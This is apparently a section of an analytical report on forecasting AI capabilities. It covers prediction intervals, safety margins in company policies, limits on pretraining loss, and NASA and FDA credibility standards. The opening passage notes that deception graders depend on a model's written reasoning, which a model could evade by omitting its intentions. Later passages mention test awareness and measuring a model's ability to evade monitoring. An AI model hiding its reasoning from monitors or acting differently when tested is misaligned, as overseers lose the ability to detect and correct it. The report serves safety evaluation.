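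Simulated conversations reduce this problem, since GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness in them at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. They do not help with failures that the grader cannot detect. The graders for deceptive behaviour rely on the model's written reasoning both before and after release. If a model learned to leave its intentions out of that reasoning, the graders would count fewer cases of deception in both periods, and the prediction would still look accurate.

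## Upper bounds and safety margins

Forecasts usually give the most likely value or the median, and outcomes exceed a median half the time. A median is good enough for deciding how many chips to order. Arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper bound, a level the model will almost certainly not exceed, because an underestimate there does far more harm than an overestimate. The ranges forecasters publish around a median are often too narrow to provide one. Cotra's range for the best time horizon of 2026 ended at 40 hours, the 80th percentile, and even if Cotra is perfectly calibrated, one outcome in five will exceed an 80th percentile.

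### Three ranges around one forecast

A shaded band around a trend line can mean several things. In an invented example, 12 frontier models are released three months apart, and their time horizons double every 3.6 months. The latest model has a horizon of 27 hours and lies on the trend line. Individual models typically fall half a doubling above or below the line, a factor of about 1.4. Extending the line by three months gives a horizon of 48 hours.

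A confidence interval on the trend line covers only the position of the line. Measured in doublings, it extends this far on either side:

t × s × √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

Here n is the number of models, s is their typical distance from the line, x₀ is the date of the forecast and x̄ is the average release date. S is the sum of the squared distances between the release dates and their average. The multiplier t is about 2.2 for a 95% interval with 12 models. The result is 0.69 doublings in either direction, or a range from 30 to 77 hours.

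The next model may land above or below the line, as the earlier ones did. A prediction interval allows for this by adding 1 under the root:

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

This gives a prediction interval of plus or minus 1.31 doublings, or 19 to 119 hours. If the danger level is 100 hours, the next model looks safe only when judged by the confidence interval, because the prediction interval extends above that level.

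| Range | What it covers | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | The trend line in three months | 77 hours |
| 95% prediction interval | One new model in three months | 119 hours |
| Limit with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low | One new model in three months | 260 hours |
| Worst-case bound | Any model, even if the trend breaks | These data cannot set one |

More data would shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing, but the prediction interval would still extend at least about a factor of two either way, because individual models would still scatter around the line. A 95% prediction interval leaves a 2.5% chance of a result above its upper limit. If a company releases four models in the period, and each has that chance independently, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is nearly 10%. The calculated chance of exceeding the 260-hour limit is much lower,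 but the calculation assumes that the scatter follows a bell curve even in its far tail, and 12 models are far too few to check that.

A worst-case bound is the widest because it must hold even if developers change how they build models. The scatter in past data contains no information about such changes, so the bound has to come from an argument, for example about the most compute anyone could obtain or the fastest growth rate anyone can justify. Zhang and colleagues' 98% boundary is not a worst-case bound because it allows 2% of models to exceed it by any amount.

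METR's 97.5% upper limit for OpenAI's best model by April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. It is one of the few upper limits that someone has used in a real safety judgement. That same month, a competitor had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which METR found could work for "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

This doesn't refute the limit, which applied only to OpenAI. METR had also enlarged its task suite in the meantime, and if that raised the limit as much as it raised GPT-5's horizon, the limit would be about 21 hours. But the industry's best model came close to or exceeded a level that METR's calculation had treated as very unlikely for one of the industry's leading companies. The model's measurement also gives only a minimum, so it cannot support an upper bound.

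### What the ranges leave out

These calculations start from test results, usually for models already on sale, and treat the results as correct. Epoch AI publishes a range for each model's index score, and the ranges are not always symmetrical. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. The upper end is 4.4 points above the estimate, more than a fifth of the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

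Better tools also improve models after the test, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's bug fixing. An upper bound for a hosted model has to cover the best tools anyone will build before the developer tests the model again. For an open-weight model, that period has no end, because the developer cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

Further post-training can also raise a model's ability considerably, as it did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A trend line through released models already includes the usual gains from one model to the next, so a forecaster should not count them twice. The line omits improvements made to a particular model after it was tested.

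Companies also have models that the public has not seen. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's graphs, published in early December, contained three internal models dated August, September and November 2026. The earlier estimate put public models about three months behind the company's best internal one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months. The 48-hour figure in the invented example could then apply to a model that already exists inside a company, rather than one due in three months.

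### A threshold of 100 hours

Suppose a company requires much stronger safeguards at a 50% time horizon of 100 hours, and the best measured horizon is 27 hours, as it was in November 2026. The threshold is log₂(100/27), or 1.9, doublings away, which would take about 7 months at the rate METR reported that month.

If the true horizon is twice the measured one, the company is one doubling closer and has about 3 months left. An error of that size is realistic, given the uncertainty in the human times. A bound should also allow for the doubling time halving, which could happen if progress in public models sped up as much as METR estimates it has at Anthropic.

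The table gives the months until the best model reaches 100 hours.

| Best model's true horizon today | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 2.4 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (as measured) | 6.8 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| 54 hours (twice the measured level) | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 96 hours (twice the measured level, in an internal model three months ahead) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the company has six days or less, and a 5% gain from better tools would take the model over the threshold.

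The measurement could also be wrong in the other direction. If the true horizon were 13.5 hours and there were no hidden lead, the company would have more than ten months. Given the evidence about human times, this is at least as plausible as the 54-hour case, but a safety margin exists to cover unfavourable errors.

The example also assumes that harm begins at exactly 100 hours. A real threshold is an expert judgement, and a model could become dangerous well below it, so part of the margin must also cover that possibility.

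### Margins in company policies and the European Code

Developers have written rules for this problem since 2023. Most early rules depended on effective compute, which is the compute that a fixed older training method would need to match a new model's performance. Better training methods therefore count as extra compute.

| Rule | When to test again | Size of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
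| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | An adequate buffer, with no figure |
| OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Every twofold increase in effective compute, or after a major breakthrough | No figure |
| European Code of Practice, 2025 | At trigger points that the company chooses | Appropriate to the risk, allowing for the accuracy of similar past assessments |

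Anthropic's original rule was the most explicit. Its tests were supposed to trigger an alarm when effective compute reached one-sixth of the level of concern. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the alarm, and its effective compute then grows fourfold before the next test. That leaves a factor of 1.5 for all other errors combined. Anthropic proposed pretraining loss as one way to track effective compute. At Chinchilla's scale, a 1% error in loss is equivalent to a factor of nearly two in compute, so an error of less than 1% could use up the remaining margin. Anthropic did not publish any record of forecast errors from which it had derived the fourfold or sixfold figure.

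The October 2024 version of the policy kept the fourfold rule and added a test after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure. It also asked its evaluators for informal forecasts of how much the results would improve before the next round. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally and relies heavily on risk reports every three to six months. At the November doubling rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six.

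Google DeepMind sets the alert threshold for each of its early-warning evaluations low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching the dangerous capability. The 2025 versions of its framework no longer tie testing to a fixed multiple of compute. Instead, the company may test more often or lower the alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate. This is sensible, because the right buffer depends on the speed of progress. But the framework gives no error rate by which an outsider could judge whether a buffer is adequate.

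OpenAI's April 2025 framework treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. This is the right starting point for an upper bound, but OpenAI does not specify how far a model's true ability might exceed the test result.

The three companies chose steps of two, four and six for much the same purpose. They might have had reasons to differ, but none of them published forecast errors that would justify its number. Of these rules, only the European Code asks companies to consider past accuracy when they set a margin, and it doesn't explain how.

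One way would be to use the record of misses directly. A company could list its past forecasts, calculate by what factor each outcome exceeded the forecast, and set the margin to the largest such factor. If the next forecast is as hard as the n earlier ones, the chance that its miss will be the largest so far is

1/(n + 1)

To reduce this chance to 1%, the company needs 99 comparable forecasts. The public record since 2021 amounts to about five independent years, which would leave a chance of one in six, and only if developers do not change how they build models. A frontier developer could collect internal forecasts much faster, at least for pretraining loss, which would be a good reason to keep the complete list.

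### Limits on pretraining loss

A developer can also impose an upper bound instead of predicting one. Pachocki proposed this on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published its loss data. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the argument is that benchmarks quickly stop being useful, while loss has remained the same measure for years and falling loss has reliably preceded new abilities.

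*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Once developers reached the milestone, a further limit would follow.

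Under such an agreement, nobody would need to forecast when the loss will reach 0.70. But setting the limit safely above 0.70 would still require knowing what a model with that loss can do. Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear around that level and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. The proposal therefore includes no measured error from which to derive a margin.

Pachocki raised four difficulties in the original post: companies measure loss on different text, loss does not translate into performance on particular tasks, it does not reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. The floor matters because the same fall in loss is a larger share of the reducible loss when the floor is close. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if the floor is 0.30.

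Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan accepted that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The limit would not account for gains from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

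Developers could also manipulate the measured loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan notes that a different training set-up or a different format for the evaluation text would change it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose that one token in 300 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. These tokens alone would add almost 0.05 to the average loss, enough to hide more than three months of progress at OpenAI's recent steep rate. Avoiding the letter would hardly affect what the model can do.

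Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Progress might be unusually fast once they crossed the limit.

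Comparing models from different companies is the easiest of these problems to solve. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses are 0.76 and 0.58, and only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

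A loss limit's failure to account for reinforcement learning is more serious, because the limit constrains only the base model. The finished model can keep improving while the base model stays within the limit. In a safety case, a loss limit is therefore at most one part of an upper bound.

Larsen and colleagues still think a simple limit would be good, with nobody training a model with a lower loss for the next few months, though they consider it weaker than other ways of slowing development. They think it would be harder to game than a rule requiring a viable safety case, because it sets a concrete number. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute or mandatory delays before deployment. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, called loss a natural measure to set limits around.

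Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's wording already allowed for other measurements, so the two differ less than the exchange suggests. The added quantities are closer to what could cause harm, but they are harder to measure, and nobody has a record of forecasting the last two. Loss has by far the best forecasting record but is the least informative about danger, so combining the measures doesn't by itself produce a bound with a known error.

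### Wide bounds and frequent tests

An obvious objection to honest bounds is that they would be too wide to use. The 100-hour example can be turned around to find the measured horizon at which the company must act:

trigger level = threshold / (k × 2^(w/d))

Here d is the doubling time, and w is the longest time between tests plus the time needed to put safeguards in place. The factor k covers errors that do not depend on w. The table uses a doubling time of 3.6 months and a factor of 2 for measurement error. If evaluators can test only public models, k includes a further factor of 1.8 for the lead that internal models have over public ones.

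| | w = 6 months | w = 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on public models only | 9 hours | 23 hours |
| Tests on internal models as well | 16 hours | 41 hours |

With six months' delay and no access to internal models, the company must act when the measured horizon reaches 9 hours, less than a tenth of the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that level by February 2026. A company that applied this bound would have had to start strengthening its safeguards then, at considerable cost, for a danger that might still have been more than a year away. A developer could reasonably object that such a rule applies to every new model and so does not help distinguish between them.

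The usual reply is to test more often, which leaves less to predict. Reducing the delay from six months to one raises the trigger level by a factor of 2.6, and testing internal models raises it by a further factor of 1.8. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This could allow such internal testing if the evaluators may test new models as soon as they exist.

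However, frequent tests do not reduce the factor of 2 for measurement error, because any errors in the human times behind a task suite affect every monthly test equally. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each monthly test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The tests also have to be updated as the models improve.

The larger difficulty is that w includes the time needed to respond. If securing a company's computers against theft takes six months, testing every month does not shorten that work. Monthly tests help most when the developer only has to switch on existing safeguards, such as monitoring or restricted access to a hosted model. A single large training run can also raise capability by several months' progress between two tests, which is why the older policies counted compute as well as time.

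Frequent testing therefore works well for dangers that a developer can contain within weeks of noticing them, but not for releasing a model's weights, which nobody can reverse, or for a model that could do serious damage inside the company before its first full test. In those cases the developer needs the wide bound. If that bound is unusable, the developer has to show that its forecast errors are smaller than those assumed here.

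## Capability forecasts judged by engineering credibility standards

Engineers who rely on computer simulations also have to show how far others can trust the results. NASA has a standard for this in spaceflight. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has one for medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises it. A developer could use either standard to examine a capability forecast, although both were written for other kinds of prediction.

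### The accident behind NASA's standard

On 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam had penetrated the wing's heat-resistant tiles. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, which reproduces part of the accident investigators' report, explains that the estimate was unreliable because Crater was suitable for debris of around three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model.

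Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage from small debris in tests and partly because it did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. For the reinforced carbon panels along the wing's leading edge, they used a second formula, calibrated on ice in 1984. That formula predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would break through, and one of the possible impacts they considered struck the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they concluded that it would not break through even at that angle.

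The investigators found that the foam had in fact critically damaged the leading edge, and Spaceflight Now also reproduces their findings. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

Twice, a calculation predicted serious damage, and the engineers reduced the estimate using a correction that nobody had tested under those conditions. AI developers could make the same mistake with capability forecasts. A developer whose last few forecasts were too high may feel justified in discounting the next one, but the earlier errors may not carry over once training methods have changed.

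The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA develop, validate and maintain physics-based models of debris damage (*Recommendations*, 2003). A follow-up team then looked for lessons that applied to the whole agency, and its work led to a general standard for simulations (*NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*). When NASA asked its ten centres in 2008 whether they agreed with adopting the standard, five said no (NASA, 2010). The agency adopted it that year, and the current revision is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024).

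### Verification, validation, uncertainty and applicability

Both standards depend on a few terms that people often confuse.

Verification checks whether a computer program solves the intended equations correctly and how large its numerical errors are. It needs no real-world data. The Chinchilla law failed verification because the fitting program stopped before it found the best fit.

Validation, unlike verification, requires real outcomes that are independent of the data used to build the model. Adjusting a model until it agrees with data is calibration, and a scaling law that closely fits the training runs used to build it has only been calibrated.

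Uncertainty quantification is the work of calculating how far errors in the inputs, the assumptions and the numerical solution could move the result.

Applicability is how relevant a model's validation is to its planned use. NASA uses the term "domain of validation" for the range of inputs over which a model has matched real data. The foam was far larger than the debris in Crater's domain of validation, so Crater's good record with small debris had little relevance to the decision.

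### NASA's factors and levels

NASA first rates the simulation's influence on a decision from 1 (negligible) to 5 (controlling) and the consequence of a wrong decision from I (negligible) to V (catastrophic). The two ratings place the decision in a green, yellow or red box on a grid. For decisions in the red boxes, NASA expects full compliance with the standard's 43 requirements.

NASA then rates 11 factors from 0 to 4. Five concern how engineers built the simulation: the origin and quality of their data, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the work. The other six concern a particular use of the simulation: whether that use resembles earlier ones, the quality of the inputs, uncertainty, robustness (how well the engineers know which inputs change the result most), and the technical review and management of that use. The validation levels are the most relevant here.

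| Level | What the engineers must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | Too little evidence for level 1 |
| 1 | The ideas behind the simulation are correct and suit the problem |
| 2 | Some important results match data from a similar system |
| 3 | All important results match data from the real system in a representative environment, over much of its operating range |
| 4 | All results match data from the real system in its actual environment, over its full operating range |

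Work must meet level 1 before it can reach a higher level, however well the results match. Work that misses one condition of a level receives the level below. NASA also warns against combining the factors into a total, since good data cannot make up for missing validation. The scale rates how rigorous the work was and, as NASA put it in 2010, "does not purport to measure credibility", though its premise is that more rigorous work generally deserves more trust.

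### ASME's steps and the FDA's guidance

The medical standard is ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40. Its central rule is that the evidence for a model should match how much people rely on it and how bad a wrong decision would be. The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) extends this approach, and the FDA's 2024 webinar of the same title presents it in nine steps.

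The first step is to state the question of interest, which must be about the real world, not the model. Whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load is specific enough, but "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The second step is to define the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be.

The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk combines model influence, the weight of the model's output compared with the other evidence, and decision consequence, the harm a wrong decision would do. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* shows how the same simulation can carry different risks. In one context of use, the simulation is the only evidence for a change to the plates'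 design. In the other, engineers also test real plates and rely mainly on those tests, so the simulation has much less influence.

In the remaining steps, the manufacturer chooses the kinds of evidence to collect and sets a target for each, with stricter targets for higher risk. For example, the lowest grade for the number of physical samples in a validation test is one sample, the middle grade is several, and the highest is enough for proper statistical analysis. The manufacturer explains in advance why the planned evidence would be sufficient, ideally discussing the plan with the FDA. It then collects the evidence, judges whether that evidence is sufficient, and writes a report on the model's credibility, separate from the simulation results.

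### One forecast taken through the steps

A developer might ask, "Will the next model stay below the capability threshold until the next scheduled test?" This is too vague for the first step because it doesn't specify which models count, who equips them, or what crossing the threshold means. With the earlier 100-hour threshold, a better version would be, "In the next three months, will any model the company trains, released or not, reach a 50% time horizon of 100 hours on a fixed set of tasks, with the best available tools?"

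Even this version is about a test score, while the danger is something a model might do outside the test. The developer would need a separate argument that models below 100 hours cannot do it. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) warns about this kind of gap in simulations of an artificial hip, which may agree well with laboratory tests and still mislead if users underestimate how many steps a patient takes in a year. Similarly, an accurate forecast for public models would mislead a company whose danger comes from an internal model.

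To define the context of use, suppose first that the forecast is the company's only reason for waiting until the three months are over to test. Its influence would then be high, at level 4 on NASA's scale, because there are plenty of test results for similar models but none for a model that does not exist yet. If crossing the threshold unnoticed could be catastrophic, the decision falls in a red box.

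Now suppose the company also runs short tests on each new model every month and uses the forecast only to decide when a full test is due. Because the company then has some test results for the model itself, the forecast's influence falls to level 2, and the box turns yellow even if the consequence is catastrophic. If those results were very limited, the influence would be level 3, and the box would still be red. The consequence is lower if the company can respond by restricting a hosted model, and higher if the danger is theft of the model's weights.

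The next steps set how much evidence the company needs, counted in past forecasts whose outcomes are known. If the company wants 95% confidence that its upper bound fails at most once in 20 forecasts, it needs 59 independent forecasts without a failure. At four forecasts a year, that would take almost 15 years. Two years of quarterly forecasts without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 31%.

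A forecast alone therefore cannot meet a strict target any time soon. The company can either collect more evidence, which is slow, or rely less on the forecast, which it can do immediately by testing more often. More frequent testing helps only to the extent that the tests detect the danger.

Setting the target in advance matters as much as how strict it is. A company that decides what counts as sufficient after seeing its forecast record can always find a standard it meets. The FDA lets a manufacturer argue that a model that missed its target is still adequate, but the original target stays in the report for reviewers to see.

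### Four predictors on NASA's factors

The table scores four predictors on NASA's technical factors, assuming a developer that asks the 100-hour question and has access to its own training data. The scores are this report's own, not NASA's, and another assessor could reasonably set many of them one level higher or lower.

On a strict reading, all four predictors would score 0 for validation, because level 1 requires a correct account of how the system works, and AI has no accepted theory of when abilities appear. The validation row leaves out that requirement and places every predictor at level 1 or higher, to show how their records differ.

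| Factor | Loss scaling law | Observational scaling law | Time-horizon trend | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data used to build it | 3: the developer's own runs, with precise losses | 1: public scores, with some compute figures estimated and possible leaks of test questions | 2: METR's own tests, but few timed humans on the longest tasks | 0: nobody can trace most answers back to data |
| Verification | 1: an error in the best-known law went uncorrected for two years | 1: published formulas that other researchers have reused | 2: METR audited its fitting method, and outsiders refitted the data | 0: no written method leads from evidence to answer |
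| Validation, without the need for a theory | 1: errors as low as 0.2%, but in loss and not in capability | 1: a 98% bound roughly held on four of six benchmarks, for open-weight models | 2: the faster of two published rates stayed within a factor of 1.7 for 21 months | 1: a survey did well on 2025 benchmarks, but a 2026 median was out of date before polling ended |
| Similarity to earlier uses | 0: it cannot answer a question about capability | 1: it gives an upper bound, but a record-size run is outside its tested range | 2: METR relied on it for a similar decision in 2025 | 1: panels can answer the question, but mostly forecast public models |
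| Inputs to this forecast | 3: the planned size and data, which the developer knows | 3: the planned compute, which the developer knows | 2: the latest model's horizon, with a wide but estimated error | 0: whatever each forecaster happens to know |
| Uncertainty | 1: one published interval was about 50 times too narrow | 2: a stated error rate, which a backtest checked | 2: estimates of most errors, though the published range omits some | 1: ranges that do not separate the causes of error |
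| Robustness | 3: measured effects of tuning, the floor and the range of runs | 2: measured effects of a few choices, such as the shape of the curve | 3: measured effects of tasks, curve shape and human times | 1: one product announcement shifted the answers noticeably |

The loss scaling law has the best data but still fails because it predicts the wrong quantity, which a total score would hide. The time-horizon trend has the most even scores, mostly because METR and its critics have put effort into finding its faults. A bound that applied the observational law's stated error rate to the frontier models METR tests would be more useful than any of the four forecasts.

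The expert panel scores low because NASA's factors rate whether someone else can inspect and repeat the work, which nobody can do with a judgement in a person's head. Its forecasts can still be more accurate than those of other methods. In 2025, survey respondents predicted research-task scores far better than a fitted curve did. Penalising judgements that others can't inspect still seems reasonable in a safety case, because a reviewer has to decide whether to believe the forecast before knowing how it turns out. A panel could raise its scores by recording the evidence and reasoning behind each answer, as Steinhardt did with the expected sources of improvement on MATH.

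The scores also depend on who assesses the forecast. An outsider usually knows neither the size of a company's next model nor the results of its small training runs, so the loss law's scores for data and inputs would each drop from 3 to 0 or 1.

The table leaves out review and management because they depend more on the organisation than on the method, but NASA's requirements for them would still be useful to developers. At the highest level of review, independent reviewers must reproduce the results. Outsiders have reproduced the analyses behind the Chinchilla law and METR's trend, but they cannot do so for a company's unpublished forecasts. NASA also requires engineers to record every known defect in a simulation and track it until it is resolved. With such a record, a company using a published scaling law would at least know which constants to distrust.

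### Where the standards fit badly

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models based on physical or biological mechanisms and excludes purely statistical and machine-learning models, so a scaling law would be outside its scope. ASME (2026) lists standards for solid mechanics, fluid flow, nuclear systems, medical devices and manufacturing, but none specifically for statistical prediction or machine learning. NASA considers its standard generally applicable to all its models and simulations, but the standard's validation factor also begins with a sound account of the system.

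There is a technical reason for this preference. Viceconti and colleagues divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

observed value − predicted value = data error + model error + numerical error

Data error comes from imperfect measurements, model error from incomplete knowledge of the mechanism, and numerical error from solving the equations approximately. Verification is meant to show that the numerical error is small. If it is, and the data errors average out to zero over many experiments, the average difference between predictions and measurements in a validation test is the model error.

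Most physics-based models have small errors over a wide range of inputs, and the error grows gradually outside that range. For instance, a simulation may assume that a metal part springs back after bending. This is accurate until the load is high enough to deform the metal permanently, and the error increases smoothly beyond that load. An engineer can therefore justify some use outside the tested range, and knows in which direction the model becomes unreliable.

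Statistical models are not guaranteed to fail this gradually. Viceconti and colleagues say such models are "never truly validated", because the only argument for trusting them is that they have worked so far. For models that combine some mechanism with fitted curves, their first guess is that predictions should not be trusted outside the range of validated inputs, and that validation should cover many points within that range.

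Taken literally, this advice would rule out almost every forecast of the next frontier model, because that model is nearly always outside the tested range in compute, training method or date. This seems too strict for pretraining loss, which researchers have sometimes predicted accurately far outside the tested range. But other loss predictions were much less accurate over shorter extrapolations, and nobody could tell beforehand which ones would be. The advice therefore suits safety decisions better than the successful forecasts suggest.

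Engineering credibility standards also fit capability forecasts poorly because the largest training runs are hard to repeat. A laboratory can make 20 more concrete strips or implants and break them all. A company trains its largest model once, and by the time it could afford to repeat the run, it would be using a different recipe. Spaceflight has a milder version of this problem, so NASA accepts data from a similar system or a more detailed simulation when tests on the real system are impossible. For AI, the obvious similar systems are smaller models, which work well for predicting loss but not for predicting an ability that none of them has.

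The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies parts of the medical approach to AI models that produce evidence about drugs. It keeps V&V 40's first three steps (question of interest, context of use and model risk), but its plan for collecting evidence is specific to AI and covers matters such as training data. It also provides for maintaining a model's credibility over its lifetime. A capability forecast is a different kind of prediction, but a developer could likewise keep the first three steps unchanged and work out new rules for the evidence.

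A 0 for missing theory may reflect the state of the science rather than careless work, and to that extent developers can fairly object to having their forecasts judged by rules for simulations of metal and bone. But that doesn't make the forecasts any safer to rely on. If a forecast falls outside a standard's scope, the developer can't pass the standard and still has to justify trusting the forecast in some other way.

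### What weather forecasters do differently

One such justification is a long record. People trust many statistical predictions, such as weather forecasts. Most weather forecasts start from a physical simulation of the atmosphere, but forecasters correct its output statistically. Some weather services now also run machine-learning models that are trained on past weather and have no built-in equations for air and heat. If people can rely on these models, the lack of a theory cannot by itself disqualify a capability forecast.

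Weather forecasts have earned trust because forecasters make new predictions and learn the outcomes of old ones every day. Suppose a service publishes a range for the next day's temperature and claims the range will be right 90% of the time. If the claim is true and the days are independent, the share of correct ranges after a year will almost always be between 87% and 93%. Neighbouring days are in fact related, so the service would need somewhat longer to reach the same precision. A company that makes one capability forecast a quarter would need 91 years to collect as many outcomes as the service collects in one year.

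Frequent scoring also exposes failures quickly. If the ranges suddenly became right only 60% of the time, the weather service would see about 12 misses in the next 30 days instead of the usual three. After the same drop, the company would expect between one and two misses in its next four forecasts. Those would take a year to observe, and that many misses could easily be bad luck. A forecasting method can therefore fail without warning and still be useful if its users find out quickly and each failure does little harm. Viceconti and colleagues mention an FDA proposal to apply this idea to medical software based on machine learning by testing the models continuously in case conditions change.

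AI developers could come closer to this than they do now. They could forecast the loss of every small training run, the benchmark scores of every saved checkpoint, and the failure rates of every released model, and score all of these forecasts. The number of forecasts would overstate the evidence, however, because a new training method can make them all wrong in the same direction. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, their average error is only as informative as that of

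n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 forecasts in one quarter are worth two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about nine. Weather services have correlated errors too, but they get a fresh set of weather every few days, while AI developers change their training methods perhaps a few times a year.

Weather also repeats itself in a way that AI progress does not. Next winter will resemble some past winter, so a statistical model can learn from similar cases. Forecasters have far fewer past cases to learn from for extreme events. Ten years of daily forecasts have about a 10% chance of including a once-in-a-century flood, and a perfect record on ordinary rain would not show that forecasters can predict one.

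The first crossing of a dangerous capability threshold is an extreme event in this sense. A forecaster who answered "not yet" every quarter would have a perfect record until the quarter when a model crossed the threshold. Developers should therefore score the predicted number, such as the time horizon, and not just whether a model crossed the threshold. They could then see errors growing while models were still below the threshold, although they could not tell from those scores how the method would perform at the threshold.
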